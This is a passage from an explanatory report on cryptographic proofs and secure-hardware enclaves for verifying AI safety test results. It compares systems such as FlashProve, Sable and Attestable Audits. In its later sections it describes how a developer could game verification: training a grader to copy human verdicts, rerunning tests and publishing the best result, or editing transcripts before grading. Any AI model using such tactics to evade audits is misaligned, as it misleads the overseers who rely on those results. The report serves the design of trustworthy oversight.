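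Proofs are now possible for larger models too. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model and describes FlashProve, a recent system from Anthropic. The table lists both alongside older systems. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) warns that figures for such systems aren't directly comparable, because the hardware and security levels differ.

| System | Largest language model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
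|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, used by South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per new token | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | Yes |

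FlashProve's time is an average over batches of 24, and Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). That suits a grader that answers "safe" or "harmful". Proving all 10,000 verdicts in the fake news test would take about 26 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). But the passage has to hold both the instructions and the transcript, so it is too short for a long conversation.

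Sable can handle 16,384 tokens. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, 10,000 proofs would cost $640 and take one GPU about 11 days, which is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model without proofs. Each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs, or two tests of this size, would reveal them entirely. Sable is therefore suitable only for graders whose weights are already public.

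The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the original grader. Proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic, so the developer has to convert the grader first. The converted Qwen2.5-32B in Sable chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's converted model did so at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Verdicts would probably change less often, because ordinary text often has several reasonable next words. Even so, the developer would have to grade with the converted model from the start, because otherwise the proof would cover a different model from the one that did the grading.

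An outsider still has to trust the mathematics and the software. According to Solberg, FlashProve's creators checked their protocol with a computer proof assistant but only tested the software that runs it. The system that South and colleagues used also needs a one-time setup with secret random numbers, and anyone who recovered them all could forge proofs. Many people contribute these numbers, and the setup is safe if at least one of them destroys their share.

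### Running the test inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip attests to the software loaded in it by hashing that software and signing the hash with a key derived from the secret. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hash with the published software.

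Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a safety test that works this way:

1. The enclave starts and publishes a signed record of its software.
2. The developer and the auditor check that record. The developer then sends in its model and the auditor sends in the questions and scoring code, all encrypted, so neither sees the other's secrets.
3. The enclave runs the test and calculates one overall result.
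4. The chip signs a record that links the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors because its secure hardware doesn't support GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a GPU. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure seems to be for the same kind of processor running outside an enclave. At the paper's own prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, a difference of about 48 times.

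Newer GPUs have a secure mode that has greatly reduced the overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that responses in this mode took about 21% longer for Mistral-7B and 27–30% longer for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Nvidia's later Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs in secure mode, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). That should allow the use of graders too large for one GPU.

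Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026) what they believe is the first test of a company's private, near-frontier model on another organisation's secret questions inside an enclave. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the nonprofit AVERI supplied questions that no model had processed. The enclave ran the model, but AVERI's staff graded the replies themselves. The signed record can therefore support the claim that Gemini wrote the replies, but it doesn't cover the grades.

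*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the closest published match to an attested grader. A secure enclave runs a publicly known safety checker alongside a company's private AI agent. For each reply, the enclave signs a record that includes a hash of the user's input and the reply, so the user can confirm that the checker ran. A developer could adapt this to testing by having the enclave sign the checker's verdict too.

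Some developers use another company's model as a grader over the internet. For these cases, *VET Your Agent* (2025) collects proofs that an answer came from a particular outside service, so the developer can't invent it. The proof doesn't establish which model the service ran. Microsoft's confidential service partly solves this by publishing which versions of the model and its instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

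Secure hardware takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof but requires more trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the guarantees hold unless the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company collude. In their pilot, Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code was closed to inspection. Half of the paper's 30 authors work for Google. Chips can also have security flaws. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root signing secret from one generation of AMD server chips using software alone. Anyone with such a secret could sign false records.

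### Why it is harder to prove that nobody intervened

Each of these techniques supports a claim of the form

score = F(weights, instructions, transcripts)

where F is the calculation. The equation is true or false regardless of who wrote the instructions or picked the transcripts. One valid proof is enough to establish that a model can produce the score. To establish that no person was involved, a developer would have to rule out every way in which someone could have shaped the inputs or chosen among the outputs, including ways that never touched its computers.

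*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) runs into the same limit when it reruns AI systems that depend on outside data. Its protocol records the data and reuses them in the rerun, which tests consistency with the record "and never that the external event occurred". Human judgement is also an external event, so a proof system can't show whether a nurse or a chatbot wrote a file of labels.

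People can therefore intervene at several points without invalidating a proof. A hash can show whether the marking rules or answer key have changed, but not who wrote them. Staff can rewrite or delete transcripts before they are graded, and the proof will still be correct for the edited set.

The labels used to train the grader are just as hard to trace. Researchers can now prove facts about training. According to Xia and colleagues, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs chosen by an auditor. It works for models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes about 131 seconds per challenge. Other systems prove that each training step used a particular set of data. None of these systems can establish who produced the data.

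A dishonest developer could produce valid proofs of machine grading for verdicts that people had reached. It could have people grade all 10,000 transcripts, train a grader until it reproduced every verdict, publish the grader's hash and then prove each verdict. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates two things a checker needs to know: that the declared work produces the claimed result, and that nobody could feasibly have obtained a valid declaration in any other way. The trained grader would pass the first check and fail the second. An outsider could prevent this by requiring the grader's hash before the transcripts exist.

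The developer could also run the test many times, each with a genuine proof, and publish the best result. If failures vary by chance around 300 in 10,000, the best of 20 runs would have about 268, lowering the published rate from 3% to 2.7%. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave publishes a signed record when it starts, so a log with 20 starts and one result would look suspicious. But the log wouldn't include rehearsals on ordinary machines. Secret questions from an outside evaluator, like those AVERI used, would make rehearsals much less useful.

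Even perfect proofs wouldn't rule out people grading alongside the machine. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof generated later shows that the company has a model that can produce the answer, "not that it necessarily served it earlier". Staff could have read and graded every transcript, then had the model confirm their verdicts. The score would still be reproducible, and the proofs wouldn't show that people had done any grading.

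### Claims that a developer could prove now

A developer could seal off one part of the process and prove that nobody interfered there, but it can't prove that nobody was involved anywhere. The easiest claim to prove is that the grader hasn't changed since a certain date, which only requires publishing a hash and later checking the files against it. A developer could also prove that a known grader gives a particular verdict on a particular transcript, using FlashProve for short texts or Sable if the grader's weights are public.

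It would be most useful to prove that nobody changed a reply or a verdict between the list of questions and the published failure rate. To do this, a developer would run both the chatbot and the grader inside an enclave, pass each reply directly from one to the other, and have the enclave sign the failure rate. No published test seems to have done all of this, but the parts exist. People could still read the transcripts afterwards, and if the published rate matched the signed one, they couldn't have affected it.

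This would also make honest mixtures of human and machine work easier to describe. In the fake news test, the enclave would sign a total of 400 failures and the developer would publish 300, so readers could see without the developer's logs that the later review lowered the total by 100. They would still have to take the developer's word that people, and not a second model, did the reviewing. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that secure hardware runs whatever code someone gives it and cannot record who did the reviewing.

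The same approach could support a narrower version of the claim in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic used no human labels for harmlessness. A developer could prove that a named model produced each of the 182,831 labels, and then prove that training used exactly that file. At Sable's price, proving the labels would cost at most about $11,700 if each request fit within 4,096 tokens. Proving the training would take much more computation. Xia and colleagues report two to four minutes to prove a single step of a limited kind of training on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The proofs would cover only that file of labels, not the human preferences that shaped the model that wrote them.

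Extra computing may not be the main obstacle to using secure hardware. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and reviewing each other's code delayed them more. A developer would also have to decide before the test to run it in an enclave, because an enclave can't sign a record of grading that already happened elsewhere.
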